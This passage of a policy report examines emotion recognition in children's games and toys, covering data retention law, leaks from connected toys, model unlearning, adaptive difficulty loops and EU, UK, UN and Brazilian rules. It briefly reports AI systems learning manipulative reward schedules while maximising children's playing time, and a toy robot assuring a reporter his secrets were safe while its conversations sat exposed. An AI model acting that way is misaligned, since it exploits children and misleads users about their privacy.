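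The way a child handles the controls is another possible signal. Sykes and Brown found in *Affective Gaming* (2003) that players pressed the gamepad's buttons harder when the game was more difficult. This signal is ambiguous too, since a hard press may come from frustration, excitement or a sticky button. Using it may also bring the game back under stricter rules. The European Commission's draft guidelines count the way a person types as a possible source of biometric data, so software that infers anger from a child's button presses could be emotion recognition under the AI Act, though software that only counts failed jumps probably isn't.

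The simplest method is to ask the child. A game could show a few faces after a level and let the child tap one, or ask "Was that too hard?" But Read and MacFarlane, who developed the Smileyometer, a row of five faces from "awful" to "brilliant", found that younger children tend to choose the happiest face for almost everything. Asking whether the child wants to play the level again is more useful. Questions interrupt play, so a game cannot ask them continuously, and a child may not want to answer. But the child knows what the game is asking and can refuse by ignoring it.

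### How long companies may keep the data

Since 2013, the FTC's COPPA rule has limited how long companies may keep children's personal information. They may keep it only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the purposes they collected it for, and never indefinitely. Since 22 April 2026, they have also had to publish a written retention policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a deadline for deleting it.

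Some companies wanted exceptions to this ban. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, suggested letting online games keep children's scores, purchases and creations indefinitely, since players expect to find them again. kidSAFE asked for an exception for products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but said a company could keep information for a set time after a child last used the service if it had a business reason and explained that reason.

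The FTC set no maximum retention period, and a company may name several purposes, including improving its product and personalising content. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, wanted companies to keep data only as long as was necessary and proportionate to provide what the child or parent had asked for. The FTC thought its existing limits were enough. It also declined to make companies match each type of data with its use. A studio could therefore keep emotion labels for two years "to improve our games" if it published that purpose and could show that it reasonably needed them that long.

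Miko's retention schedule shows how hard such a policy can be to read. Miko deletes a child's profile, photo and gameplay records 24 months after the account becomes inactive, and an account becomes inactive after 24 months without a login. Read literally, this means deletion four years after the last login, though another paragraph of the policy implies two. The company deletes voice and camera inputs once it has answered the child's request, but keeps transcripts until it deletes the account. It says it saves the transcripts "without Personal Data", which would be difficult if a child has told the robot her name and school. Backups may hold deleted data for around 90 more days. Miko treats a parent's withdrawal of consent as a request to delete the account.

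A company that uploads a facial template needs a parent's consent even if it deletes the template a second later, because the FTC refused to exempt biometric data that is promptly deleted. Companies had wanted the exemption for checking users' ages and identities. One consumer group feared that companies would delete the data in a narrow sense but keep the ability to use it for other purposes. The FTC thought that protecting such sensitive data outweighed the burden of asking parents, and noted that the technology still varied in how well it worked.

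The GDPR sets no fixed retention periods either. It limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and requires companies to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need to identify the person. They must tell people how long they will keep the data, or how they will decide, and build these limits into the product and its default settings. The right to have data erased belongs to the child, who can still exercise that right as an adult, whereas COPPA gives the right to delete to the parent.

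The UK's Children's Code is more specific about what counts as necessary, in that a company should collect and keep only the minimum data needed for the parts of a service "in which a child is actively and knowingly engaged". A child who taps a face icon to rate a level is knowingly taking part, but one whose face the game reads in the background may not be, so a studio would find it hard to justify background reading under the Code.

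### Amazon's recordings and Kurbo's models

In 2023 the US Department of Justice alleged, on the FTC's behalf, that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely by default since at least May 2018. It also alleged that Amazon had misled people about their ability to delete recordings, transcripts and location data. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, and Amazon kept recordings even from inactive profiles.

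The government said that Amazon's recordings of children were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand them, because children speak differently from adults. Companies that build emotion recognition have a similar incentive to keep data, since training on children's faces makes their systems more accurate. Samuel Levine, who then led consumer protection at the FTC, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and delete inactive child accounts. The order also barred Amazon from improving its products with the data it had to delete.

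The 2025 rule allows a company to train its own AI on children's data if it names the purpose, obtains consent and sets an end date. Sending the data to another company for AI training requires the separate consent described in the previous section.

Microsoft paid $20 million in 2023 to settle a case closer to gaming. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had collected information from children setting up Xbox accounts and kept it, sometimes for years, even when a parent never finished the process. The settlement required Microsoft to delete such data within two weeks if it did not get a parent's consent.

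In 2022 the FTC took action against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that collected data on the weight, food and exercise of children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had not properly notified parents or obtained their consent, and that it kept the data until a parent asked for its deletion. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data it had collected illegally from children under 13. It also had to destroy any models or algorithms built with them. The FTC had used this remedy a year earlier against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. A studio that trained an emotion detector on children's faces without valid consent could therefore lose the detector as well as the pictures.

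### What has leaked from toys

Connected toys have leaked children's data for more than a decade. In 2015 an intruder took data on about 6.4 million children from the electronic toy maker VTech, which later paid the FTC $650,000. In 2017 a researcher reported that CloudPets, soft toys that carried voice messages between children and their families, had left the details of more than 800,000 accounts and links to about two million recordings exposed online.

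A newer leak shows why deleting raw recordings is not enough. Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, describes how he and another security researcher found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the control panel of Bondu, which makes talking stuffed animals. Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, but the panel still held transcripts of every conversation, along with children's names, birth dates, family members and the goals their parents had set for them. Anyone who logged in could also change the toys' software. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that more than 50,000 chat logs were exposed. Bondu closed the panel within ten minutes of receiving the researchers' full report and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

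The Miko data that the senators' staff found publicly accessible contained only the robot's half of its conversations. It was still revealing, because a reply often repeats the question. The replies often included names and details, and the company removed the replies after receiving the senators' letter, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

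The leak most relevant to emotional data became public in October 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports an investigation by The Verge into a talking robot. A researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. Azdoufal could also search the conversations for words such as "suicide". Software had analysed the conversations and written descriptions of the users, including their personality traits. One record described a 52-year-old woman who "currently feels isolated". Photographs of children and short sound recordings were available at public web addresses. When a reporter asked the robot whether it shared what it heard, it answered that the reporter's secrets were safe.

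None of these reports describes a leak of emotion scores from a face or voice. But the woman's record contained the same kind of information, a guess about a feeling, and would be useful to a swindler whether or not the guess was true. A company should encrypt such records and limit which staff can read them. Thacker notes that everyone at Bondu had access because they all shared customer support work. Even with encryption and limited access, any emotion record a company keeps can leak.

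### Models trained on deleted recordings

A company can erase a child's recordings in a day and still use a model that learned from them. During training, each picture slightly adjusts many of the numbers inside the model, so after thousands of pictures nobody can identify which changes came from one child.

Traces of a child's data may remain in a trained model after the recordings are deleted. A model is often more confident about examples it trained on, and researchers have used this to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An emotion detector with seven outputs probably reveals less than a model trained to recognise faces, but it could still reveal something. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its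 status depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The authorities can order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully.

Retraining a model without a child's recordings is the surest way to remove their influence, but it can take a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining the models' outputs. To remove one child's data, the company retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining, though models trained on less data may be less accurate.

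Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which suggests a way to remove one child's data from an emotion recognition model with less computation. A studio that used children's pictures only to train that layer could discard it and train a new one without the pictures of a child who had left. To do so, the studio would have to keep the other children's pictures for longer, or at least the network's numerical descriptions of them, which might count as biometric identifiers in the United States.

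What a company should have to do with a model trained on children's recordings depends on how it got them. If it collected them illegally, letting it keep the model would let it profit from breaking the law, an incentive the Kurbo order removed. If a parent gave valid consent and later withdrew it, the withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful under the GDPR. Destroying the whole model each time would be excessive, and studios might respond by offering no useful way to withdraw. A fair compromise would be to stop using the recordings at once, leave them out of the next version, and tell parents when that version will replace the old one.

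### Whether deletion hides bias

If a studio deletes every recording, neither the studio nor outside researchers can check whether its software mislabels some children more often than others. A parent who disputes a label also has no recording to use as evidence. A studio might even delete recordings to avoid discovering such errors.

This is a good argument for keeping some recordings, but not everyone's. Hallmen and colleagues audited five models using collections that researchers had already made, without any recordings from a game company's customers. Because accuracy varied so much with recording conditions, a studio would also need pictures of children playing its own game. It could recruit and pay families for this, explain the test, and ask the children how they felt, which ordinary customer recordings would not show.

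The panel would have to be large enough to detect bias. If accuracy typically varied from one child to another by 15 percentage points (the standard deviation), testing ten children from a group would leave a margin of error of about nine points in the group's average accuracy, which could hide a serious bias. Testing 100 would reduce the margin to about three points. A studio comparing four groups would therefore need about 400 children, far fewer than might play a popular game.

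A panel will miss some errors, because volunteers may differ from other players and the software may fail in homes that nobody thought to test. A studio could let families report a wrong label and choose whether to attach the clip, so that a recording leaves the device only when someone has a reason to send it. The AI Act similarly lets makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias only when other data would not do, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends.

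## Using a child's emotions to change the game

Deleting a recording does not undo what the game did with it while the child was playing. An adaptive game that uses emotion labels works in a loop. The designer chooses a target state, such as "engaged", and the software takes a reading from the child's face or voice. If the reading is off target, the software uses a rule to choose what to change, perhaps the level, the music or the hints, and then takes another reading.

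### A maths game that listens to the player

*A Fuzzy Control System for Inductive Video Games* (Lara-Álvarez, Mitre-Hernández and colleagues, 2017) describes an arithmetic game with such a loop. The game is called "inductive" because it tries to induce feelings that help learning. It also matches the difficulty to the player's skill. The player steers a falling sum, such as 195 + 14, into the container marked with the right answer. After ten sums, a character invites the player to speak and repeats the words in an altered voice. The software uses the same speech to estimate valence (how pleasant the player's feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). A child enjoying the echo would have little reason to suspect that the game was also assessing their voice.

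The controller uses fuzzy logic, as Kozlov and colleagues' prototype does. It takes in the share of correct answers, the valence and arousal in the player's voice, and the emotional character of the previous stage's sounds. It then sets the difficulty of the next stage and the kind of sound to play during it. The game picks the closest match from a research library of sounds that people have rated for emotional effect.

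The game changes the difficulty based only on the score, raising it after a high score, lowering it after a low one and otherwise leaving it the same. The emotion reading affects only the sounds, through 24 rules. A player who sounds frustrated hears something calm and pleasant. A player who sounds bored usually hears something exciting and pleasant, but if the last sounds were already like that, the game switches to something unpleasant. In one worked example, the player's voice scores −0.72 for valence and −0.71 for arousal, where −1 is the lowest score. The previous sound was pleasant and calm, with an arousal of 2.1 on the library's nine-point scale, and the controller chooses 7.7 for the next one.

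Lara-Álvarez and colleagues tested the game on 20 secondary-school pupils. Each pupil played the game and a comparison version for 12 minutes each, in random order. The comparison version set the difficulty with a simpler formula based on the score and chose sounds at random.

| Measure | Emotion-driven version | Comparison version | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages before boredom or a similar state passed | 1.14 | 2.23 | 0.65 |
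| Stages before frustration or a similar state passed | 1.52 | 2.04 | 0.31 (could be chance) |
| Final score | 276 | 253 | 0.11 (could be chance) |

The last column is calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper. Pupils also sounded pleasantly excited in 34% of stages, compared with 27% in the comparison version.

Lara-Álvarez and colleagues concluded that their technique improves learning, but they did not test what the pupils learned, and the scores barely differed. They measured the pupils' feelings with the same voice detector that controlled the game, and report no ratings of enjoyment from the pupils themselves. The trial also cannot show that reading emotions helped, because the versions used different difficulty formulas and random sounds may be more annoying than chosen ones. A better comparison would have been a game that always played pleasant sounds and never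 analysed anyone's voice.

### Effects on learning and playing time

*A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello et al., 2010), a stronger test of learning, compared an ordinary computer tutor with a version that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from students' conversation, posture and face, and responded supportively. Among the 84 college students who took part, the emotion-sensitive tutor improved learning for those who knew little about the subject, but not for those who knew more. This suggests that emotional adaptation can help some learners, but the study used typed lessons with adults, so the result may not apply to a game for seven-year-olds.

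The best evidence on playing time involves no emotion recognition. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by Xue and colleagues at the game publisher Electronic Arts, describes software that estimates how likely players are to give up at each point in a game and adjusts the difficulty to keep them playing as long as possible. The paper reports up to 9% more engagement in the company's games and no effect on revenue. A studio that wants to use a camera for the same purpose would need to show that the camera works better. Xueersi's engagement claim for its emotion-mirroring toy does not show that emotion reading helps, because the comparison was with traditional toys, not with the same toy with its emotion reading switched off.

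None of these studies set out to test primary-school children, the main customers for emotion-reading toys. Lara-Álvarez and colleagues do not give their pupils' ages, but the pupils were in secondary school or above.

### One reading, four purposes

Affectiva, which sells software for reading facial expressions, has marketed the same webcam reading to game developers for several purposes. *Deliver on the Promise of Responsive Gaming with Emotion Recognition Software* (Deal and Zijderveld, 2016) claimed that the software could give "accurate insight into frustration levels", which developers could use to adjust the difficulty and keep people playing longer. It also proposed using the software to test how hundreds of players react to a game. For free games that make money from purchases, it suggested examining players' emotions in the three minutes before they quit or bought something, to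 help developers "identify or nurture whales", the players who spend the most. Zijderveld was Affectiva's head of marketing. The post contains no trial results and does not mention children.

| Purpose | Target | What happens when a child is labelled "bored" |
|---|---|---|
| Easing frustration | A child who keeps trying | The game changes the difficulty |
| Testing a design | A level that few players find dull | Nothing during play, but the designer reworks the level |
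| Keeping the child playing | More minutes per session | The game offers a surprise reward before the child can quit |
| Selling | More purchases | The game shows a paid item or an advertisement |

All four uses can rely on the same camera, model and label. A privacy notice that describes the purpose as "personalising play" could cover every use except testing, and a company could switch from one use to another with a software update.

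Suppose an eight-year-old has fallen off a broken bridge five times and stopped pressing buttons. The software labels her "bored 0.72". Boredom can mean that a level is too easy, but she has given up because this one is too hard. The game could respond to the label by narrowing the gap in the bridge so that she gets across, or by offering her a jetpack for $1.99.

The two versions differ only in the last step, but they give the studio opposite incentives. A studio that narrows the gap does best if the bridge is a fair challenge, while one that sells jetpacks may earn more if the bridge is too hard.

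A studio also has less incentive to correct a detector's errors when it uses the detector to sell things. Narrowing the bridge by mistake only spoils the level, but a mistaken jetpack offer can still lead to a sale. In the earlier illustration of a frustration detector, only about 16% of alerts were correct. Suppose the boredom detector is no better, and the game makes 1,000 jetpack offers. About 160 go to children who are bored and 840 to children who are not. If 2% of the bored children and 1% of the others buy, the studio sells about 12 jetpacks, eight of them to children who were not bored. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a seller may tolerate a poor detector.

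### What companies have patented and done

Game companies have looked for ways to increase spending by adapting games to each player, though the best-known examples use records of play rather than emotions. In 2017 the publisher Activision obtained a US patent on matching players in ways that encourage purchases. The system could put a novice against an expert using a weapon the novice might then want to buy. After a purchase, it could place the buyer in a match where the weapon works especially well. Activision said the patent was exploratory work by a research team and that it had not used the system in any game.

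In 2020 players sued EA in California, alleging that it secretly adjusted the difficulty of its FIFA football games to make them buy more packs of randomly chosen footballers. They withdrew the case in 2021. EA denied using such a system in the games' Ultimate Team mode and said it had given the players' lawyers technical information confirming this. The case shows how hard it is for players to find out whether a game is adapting to them. A child would be even less likely to notice, because a game can become easier without looking any different.

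### What a wrong label does inside the loop

A wrong label in a report has no effect until someone reads it, but a game that adapts to a child's emotions acts on the label at once, and the result affects the next reading. Suppose a detector always mistakes a pupil's quiet, flat voice for boredom. Under the rules of Lara-Álvarez and colleagues, the game follows a calm sound with an exciting, pleasant one. The pupil still sounds "bored" to the detector, so the game plays something unpleasant, then something exciting and pleasant again. As long as the mistake continues, the pupil will hear an unpleasant sound in every other stage without ever having been bored.

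A game's response to a wrong label can also make the label look correct. If a game mistakes a child's concentration for frustration, it makes the level easier. The child's face then relaxes, and the next reading makes the change look successful. The game therefore removes the challenge each time the child starts to concentrate. The studio's records would show a system that succeeds at calming children, but would not show that the child had wanted the harder level.

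*The Effect of Multiplayer Game Modes on Inter-Player Data* (Brooke, Crossley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well players' facial expressions predict the emotions they report. The researchers filmed 20 adults, 17 of them men, playing 12 three-minute levels in groups of four. After each level, the players rated how strongly they had felt each of 32 emotions. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict three groups of ratings, for desire, happiness and relaxation, from webcam readings of the players' expressions. A player's own face predicted these ratings better than the other players' faces did, but the researchers had difficulty getting any model's errors close to zero for desire, the rating most useful to a seller. The models could average readings over a whole level, whereas a game that reacts within seconds would have much less data.

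A designer can limit the harm from wrong emotion labels by making the game react only when a label agrees with something that happened in play, such as three failed attempts. Changes can also be small and easy to reverse. The safest option is to ask "Would you like a smaller gap?" and accept the answer, since a wrong label then leads only to an unnecessary question. But the game could ask the same question after the third fall with the camera off.

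### Whether children need the frustration

A game that removes every frustration might also reduce learning. Lara-Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that frustration and confusion can accompany learning and do not always need a remedy, but six of their rules calm any player who sounds frustrated. They suspect this calming competed with the game's rising difficulty, which may be why frustration did not pass significantly faster than in the comparison version.

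Research on learning gives the worry some support. In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (2010), Baker, D'Mello and colleagues studied students using three educational programs, including a puzzle game. Boredom lasted longest and was associated with poorer learning, while frustration was less persistent and less closely linked to poor results. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies of whether students should attempt a new kind of problem before or after being taught how to solve it. Students who struggled first did better on average, by 0.36 standard deviations.

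Defenders of adaptive games can point to the same analysis, in which the youngest pupils, in roughly the second to fifth grades, tended to do better when the teaching came first. They can also cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children develop through tasks they cannot yet do alone but can do with help. A child learns little from an impossible task. A good teacher notices when a pupil is stuck and offers a hint, and a game that does the same can give more children this help. The designer could also aim for more than keeping the child comfortable, by having the game step in only when frustration lasts several minutes.

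These replies justify helping the child without justifying hidden help. A teacher's hint is visible, and a good teacher gives fewer hints as the pupil improves. If a game secretly narrows the gap, the child may believe she has become better at jumping, and a studio that measures success in minutes played has no reason to widen it again. The trial by Lara-Álvarez and colleagues gave each pupil only 24 minutes of play, too little to show whether months of automatic easing would make children less persistent. Until someone tests that, the more cautious design is to offer help openly and let the child refuse it.

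### EU bans on manipulation and exploitation

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only to systems that aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

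The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding but include examples from toys and games. A toy would be illegal if it kept children interested by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. So would a game that analysed each child's behaviour to create unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play. Such a game does not need a camera, but emotion labels could help it time each reward. The Commission also warns about AI that simulates human feelings in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they keep using it.

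A company can break the law without intending the harm. The guidelines note that AI systems can learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed. A studio could therefore break the law if it set its software to maximise children's playing time and the software learned to use unpredictable rewards that led to compulsive play.

The harm requirement allows many ordinary adaptive games. The guidelines say the ban on exploitation should not cover AI that supports children in learning and games, so a game that narrows the gap in the bridge is very unlikely to breach it. They also say a companion may lawfully use emotion sensing to be more appealing if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

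The jetpack offer is harder to classify. The Commission calls it manipulation if a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But the AI Act bans manipulation only if significant harm is likely. One jetpack would not meet that test, although months of well-timed offers to a child who spends heavily might. The Commission recommends caution because a risk that is acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. EU consumer law might be easier to use against the offer because it does not require significant harm and bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to.

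### The UK's rules on profiling and persuasion

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the Children's Code in *Age appropriate design* (2022). The code tells companies not to use children's data in ways that are known to harm them or that conflict with official advice or the industry's own codes. The UK's chief medical officers have recommended that technology companies take a precautionary approach and remove addictive features, even though the evidence on screen use is incomplete. The ICO therefore thinks a feature that uses children's data to make it hard for them to stop using a service is likely to break the GDPR's fairness requirement.

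This standard covers the "keeping the child playing" row of the table almost exactly. The ICO tells companies to avoid offering children personalised advantages in return for longer play, to present the choice to continue in neutral terms, and to provide a pause button that lets players stop without losing progress. A surprise reward for a child who looks ready to quit would be hard to defend. The ICO's *Top tips for games designers* also recommends natural breaks between matches and prompts to take a rest. Its *Common uses of children's data in online services* (2021) lists loss of time and financial loss among the main harms to children from the use of their data.

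Under the code, personalisation that goes beyond the core service must be off by default, and the child must switch on each use separately. Profiling must also be off by default unless the company can show a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. The ICO says it will look closely at claims that a feature is part of the core service, and a studio would struggle to claim this for emotion-driven difficulty if its game could adjust to failed jumps instead.

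The code's standard on nudging is narrower than its name suggests. According to the ICO's *Nudge techniques*, it bars designs that lead children to provide unnecessary personal data or turn off privacy protections. A game character who pleads with a child to switch the camera back on would breach it, but one who recommends a jetpack might not.

The ICO's 2023 advice to the games industry went a little further on sales. The Independent's *Games developers issued new guidance on protecting children* reports that the ICO asked companies to switch off profiling for marketing by default. *New ICO Guidance on Children's Data*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the ICO also asked them to assess the risks of time-limited offers aimed at children. Another law firm, Wiggin (2023), noted that the advice did not mention profiling to sell items within a game, but thought the ICO viewed this similarly.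 The general standard on detrimental use is therefore the code's main protection against the jetpack offer.

### Emotional analytics in marketing to children

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021) says governments should ban the use of "emotional analytics" to promote products, applications or services to children. It says they should also ban profiling or targeting children of any age for commercial purposes on the basis of their actual or inferred characteristics. An inferred mood is such a characteristic, so the jetpack offer would be unlawful in a country that wrote this standard into its law, even if the label was right, the parent had consented and the child came to no harm.

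In another, much broader passage, the committee says that governments should protect children's freedom of thought by ensuring that automated systems are not used "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Read literally, this would rule out a game that calms a frustrated child, and perhaps one that plays cheerful music when she wins. The committee probably did not mean that, since it also wants digital services to support children's development, and the sentence comes straight after a warning about practices that manipulate or interfere with children's thought and belief. A sensible reading would cover hidden influence but allow help that the child can see and refuse. Still, a studio whose only aim is to ease frustration cannot assume that the committee would approve of its method.

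Brazil's *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025) forbids companies to use emotional analysis to target commercial advertising at anyone under 18. It also forbids them to build behavioural profiles of children for this purpose, even from group data. The law applies to online games that children are likely to use, wherever the developer is based. It took effect on 17 March 2026, according to *A internet não foi pensada para crianças e adolescentes. Até agora* (2026), a guide from the Brazilian children's organisation Alana.

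The Brazilian law also covers using data to prolong play. Games likely to attract children may not sell loot boxes (paid packages with random contents), and services must have default settings that prevent compulsive use. The maximum fine is 10% of the company group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation, and courts can suspend a service.

Brazil's implementing decree makes it less useful for a studio to argue that a jetpack offer inside its own game is a sale rather than commercial advertising. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) treats the use of "emotional inferences" to induce decisions against a child's best interests as a manipulative practice that exploits children's vulnerabilities. It also counts rewards for time spent as an incentive to excessive use. The data protection agency is responsible for the detailed requirements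 and enforcement. Neither the decree nor the law it implements forbids a game from narrowing the gap in the bridge because a child looks frustrated.

The United States has no comparable federal ban. COPPA controls how companies collect and share a child's data more than how a game uses the data to influence the child. In 2024 the FTC proposed requiring a parent's consent before companies could use certain data to prompt children to stay online, but it left this out of the 2025 rule. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive sales. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC alleged that the company had used Fortnite's design to trick players into unwanted purchases and had let children buy items without a parent's permission.

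## Where reading children's emotions is banned or restricted

Most rules on emotion readings depend on what a company does with them. In schools, the EU's AI Act bans the reading itself, even if the game is helpful and the parents consent. California, New York and some large retailers have restricted toys because of what their chatbots might say to children, so those restrictions stop emotion reading only when it is part of a talking toy.

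### The EU ban in schools

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The ban applies to companies that sell such systems as well as the schools that use them, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. Unlike the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, it does not require proof that the system is likely to cause harm.

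The European Commission's guidelines on banned practices give two reasons for the ban. The scientific reason is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other is the imbalance of power between a pupil and a school, since a ten-year-old cannot easily refuse a program that the teacher has told the whole class to open.

The guidelines interpret "education institutions" broadly to cover public and private institutions, pupils of any age, online and in-person lessons, and applicants for a place. But they limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, so a program may still infer confusion from a pupil's written answers. A college may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch them reading forbidden notes, but it may not use the same cameras to detect anxiety.

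The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools also covers inferring pupils' interest or attention from biometric data. Parsonage and colleagues collected webcam footage in a UK school to train software that might one day judge whether a pupil is engaged. The Act does not apply to British schools, but a school in the EU probably could not use such software in lessons.

### Therapy, safety and role-play

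The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. For therapy, a school would need a medical device with a CE mark, by which the maker declares that the device meets EU requirements. Emotion recognition that assists a pupil with autism can qualify, but general monitoring of wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with lessons cannot, nor can a system that looks for signs of depression among pupils. A school would therefore struggle to justify a toy that logs moods, like the one Hume AI describes, as a way to notice anxiety early.

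Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing vandalism does not count. Even for a medical or safety purpose, a school must limit the monitoring to the people and times for which it is strictly necessary, and check whether a less intrusive method would work. It may not reuse the data for anything else.

The guidelines also allow emotion recognition "for learning purposes in the context of a role-play", such as training actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anyone's marks or certificate. A drama game might qualify if pupils practised sounding angry and the software showed them how angry they sounded, because they would be learning to express an emotion. A fantasy role-playing game in a history lesson probably would not qualify if it read the pupils' own feelings to keep them interested.

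This allowance for role-play appears in the guidelines but not in the Act, whose only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could decide that the Act does not permit the allowance.

### One maths game in three settings

Lara-Álvarez and colleagues built an arithmetic game for secondary-school pupils that infers the player's feelings from their voice between stages and chooses its sounds accordingly. If a studio sold the game in the EU, it would illustrate where the ban begins and ends.

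The ban applies when the game is used in class, because the game infers emotions from voices in a school. It applies even though the aim is to help pupils learn, no teacher sees the readings, and the game deletes the recordings. The studio would also break the law by selling the game to schools for this use. If the microphone picked up the teacher, the game might be inferring emotions in a workplace too. The school could lawfully use a version without the voice analysis and would lose little, because the game sets its difficulty from the score alone.

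The ban applies to a game played at home if a teacher requires it as homework. The closest example in the guidelines is a language-learning app that infers emotions. People may use the app on their own, but an education institution may not require its students to use it.

The answer is less clear if the teacher only recommends the game. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the ban, argues that whether the ban applies depends on how a school relies on a system once it is part of the routine. On that view, a link in a list of optional resources is probably lawful if the school never sees who used it. A nominally voluntary game whose scores appear on the classroom wall is much closer to a requirement, because a pupil who declines will stand out.

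The ban does not apply when a parent buys the game, even if the same child plays it with the same voice analysis. The studio must still meet the Act's other duties for emotion recognition and comply with data protection law.

Some settings fall between these cases. According to the guidelines, an education institution typically has approval from the national education authorities and the power to award certificates. A private tutoring centre may have neither, and a nursery awards no certificates, though the guidelines set no minimum age for pupils. Schools may also start using a game that its studio sells only to families. *Teaching without emotions* extends "use" to reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a licence that forbids school use might not protect a studio that knows schools are using its game. It would be safer to leave the voice analysis out of any copy that a school can install.

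### The duty to tell players

Outside schools and workplaces, emotion recognition is generally legal in the EU, but since 2 August 2026 its deployers (people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) have had to tell people about it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), deployers must clearly tell everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than the first exposure. Telling only the parent is not enough.

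The European Commission (2026) gives the example of a pop-up message that appears before a computer game starts and tells players that the game is recording their faces and capturing their emotions. The right method depends on the audience and may include icons or speech. A toy for five-year-olds would need a spoken or picture notice, because most children that age can't read a pop-up.

A message at the start also reaches only the people present. If a friend sits down beside the player ten minutes later, the friend is first exposed then. A game that pauses the emotion reading when a second face appears would avoid this problem.

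The notice need not explain why the game reads emotions, although the GDPR requires companies to state their purposes. Giving notice also does not make the reading lawful, because a studio that gives proper notice may still lack a legal ground for using the data or may be manipulating the child.

The Act is less clear about who must give the notice when a toy does all its analysis itself and never contacts its maker. The parent does not have to, because the Act does not count someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. The pop-up example suggests that the Commission expects the notice to come from the game, and a maker can easily build one in.

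### High-risk duties, now due in December 2027

The AI Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it is not banned. Under the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, a talking companion could be high-risk if it is designed to infer emotions from the voice, but not merely because it chats.

Makers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce risks, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Their training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. A children's game whose model was trained mostly on adult faces and actors' voices would have trouble meeting this requirement. Makers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and keep technical records.

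The logging rules for high-risk systems could conflict with prompt deletion. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and makers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws, such as the GDPR, provide otherwise. A studio could reduce the conflict by logging faults and software versions instead of each child's moods.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A studio must tell a child that the game is reading her emotions, but until then the AI Act does not require it to show how often the readings are wrong.

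The delay may matter for longer than 16 months. As first passed, the Act applied the high-risk duties to systems already on sale only if their design later changed significantly. If the cutoff for that rule moves to the new date, a game released in 2027 could avoid the duties until its design changed significantly.

### Enforcement so far

The ban on emotion recognition in schools carries the same maximum fine as the manipulation bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement from 2 August 2025, while a report published by the Council of the EU puts the start of the enforcement rules a year later. The dates differ because the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in 2025 and its chapter on market surveillance, which covers investigations, in 2026. When the latter report was written, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce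 the rules.

Denmark was among the first to act. *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), an announcement by Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reports that the agency has completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry. No penalty under the Act appears to have been reported against a school, game studio or toy maker for reading children's emotions. With so little enforcement, unclear cases such as recommended homework may remain unsettled for years.

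### California's ban on chatbot toys

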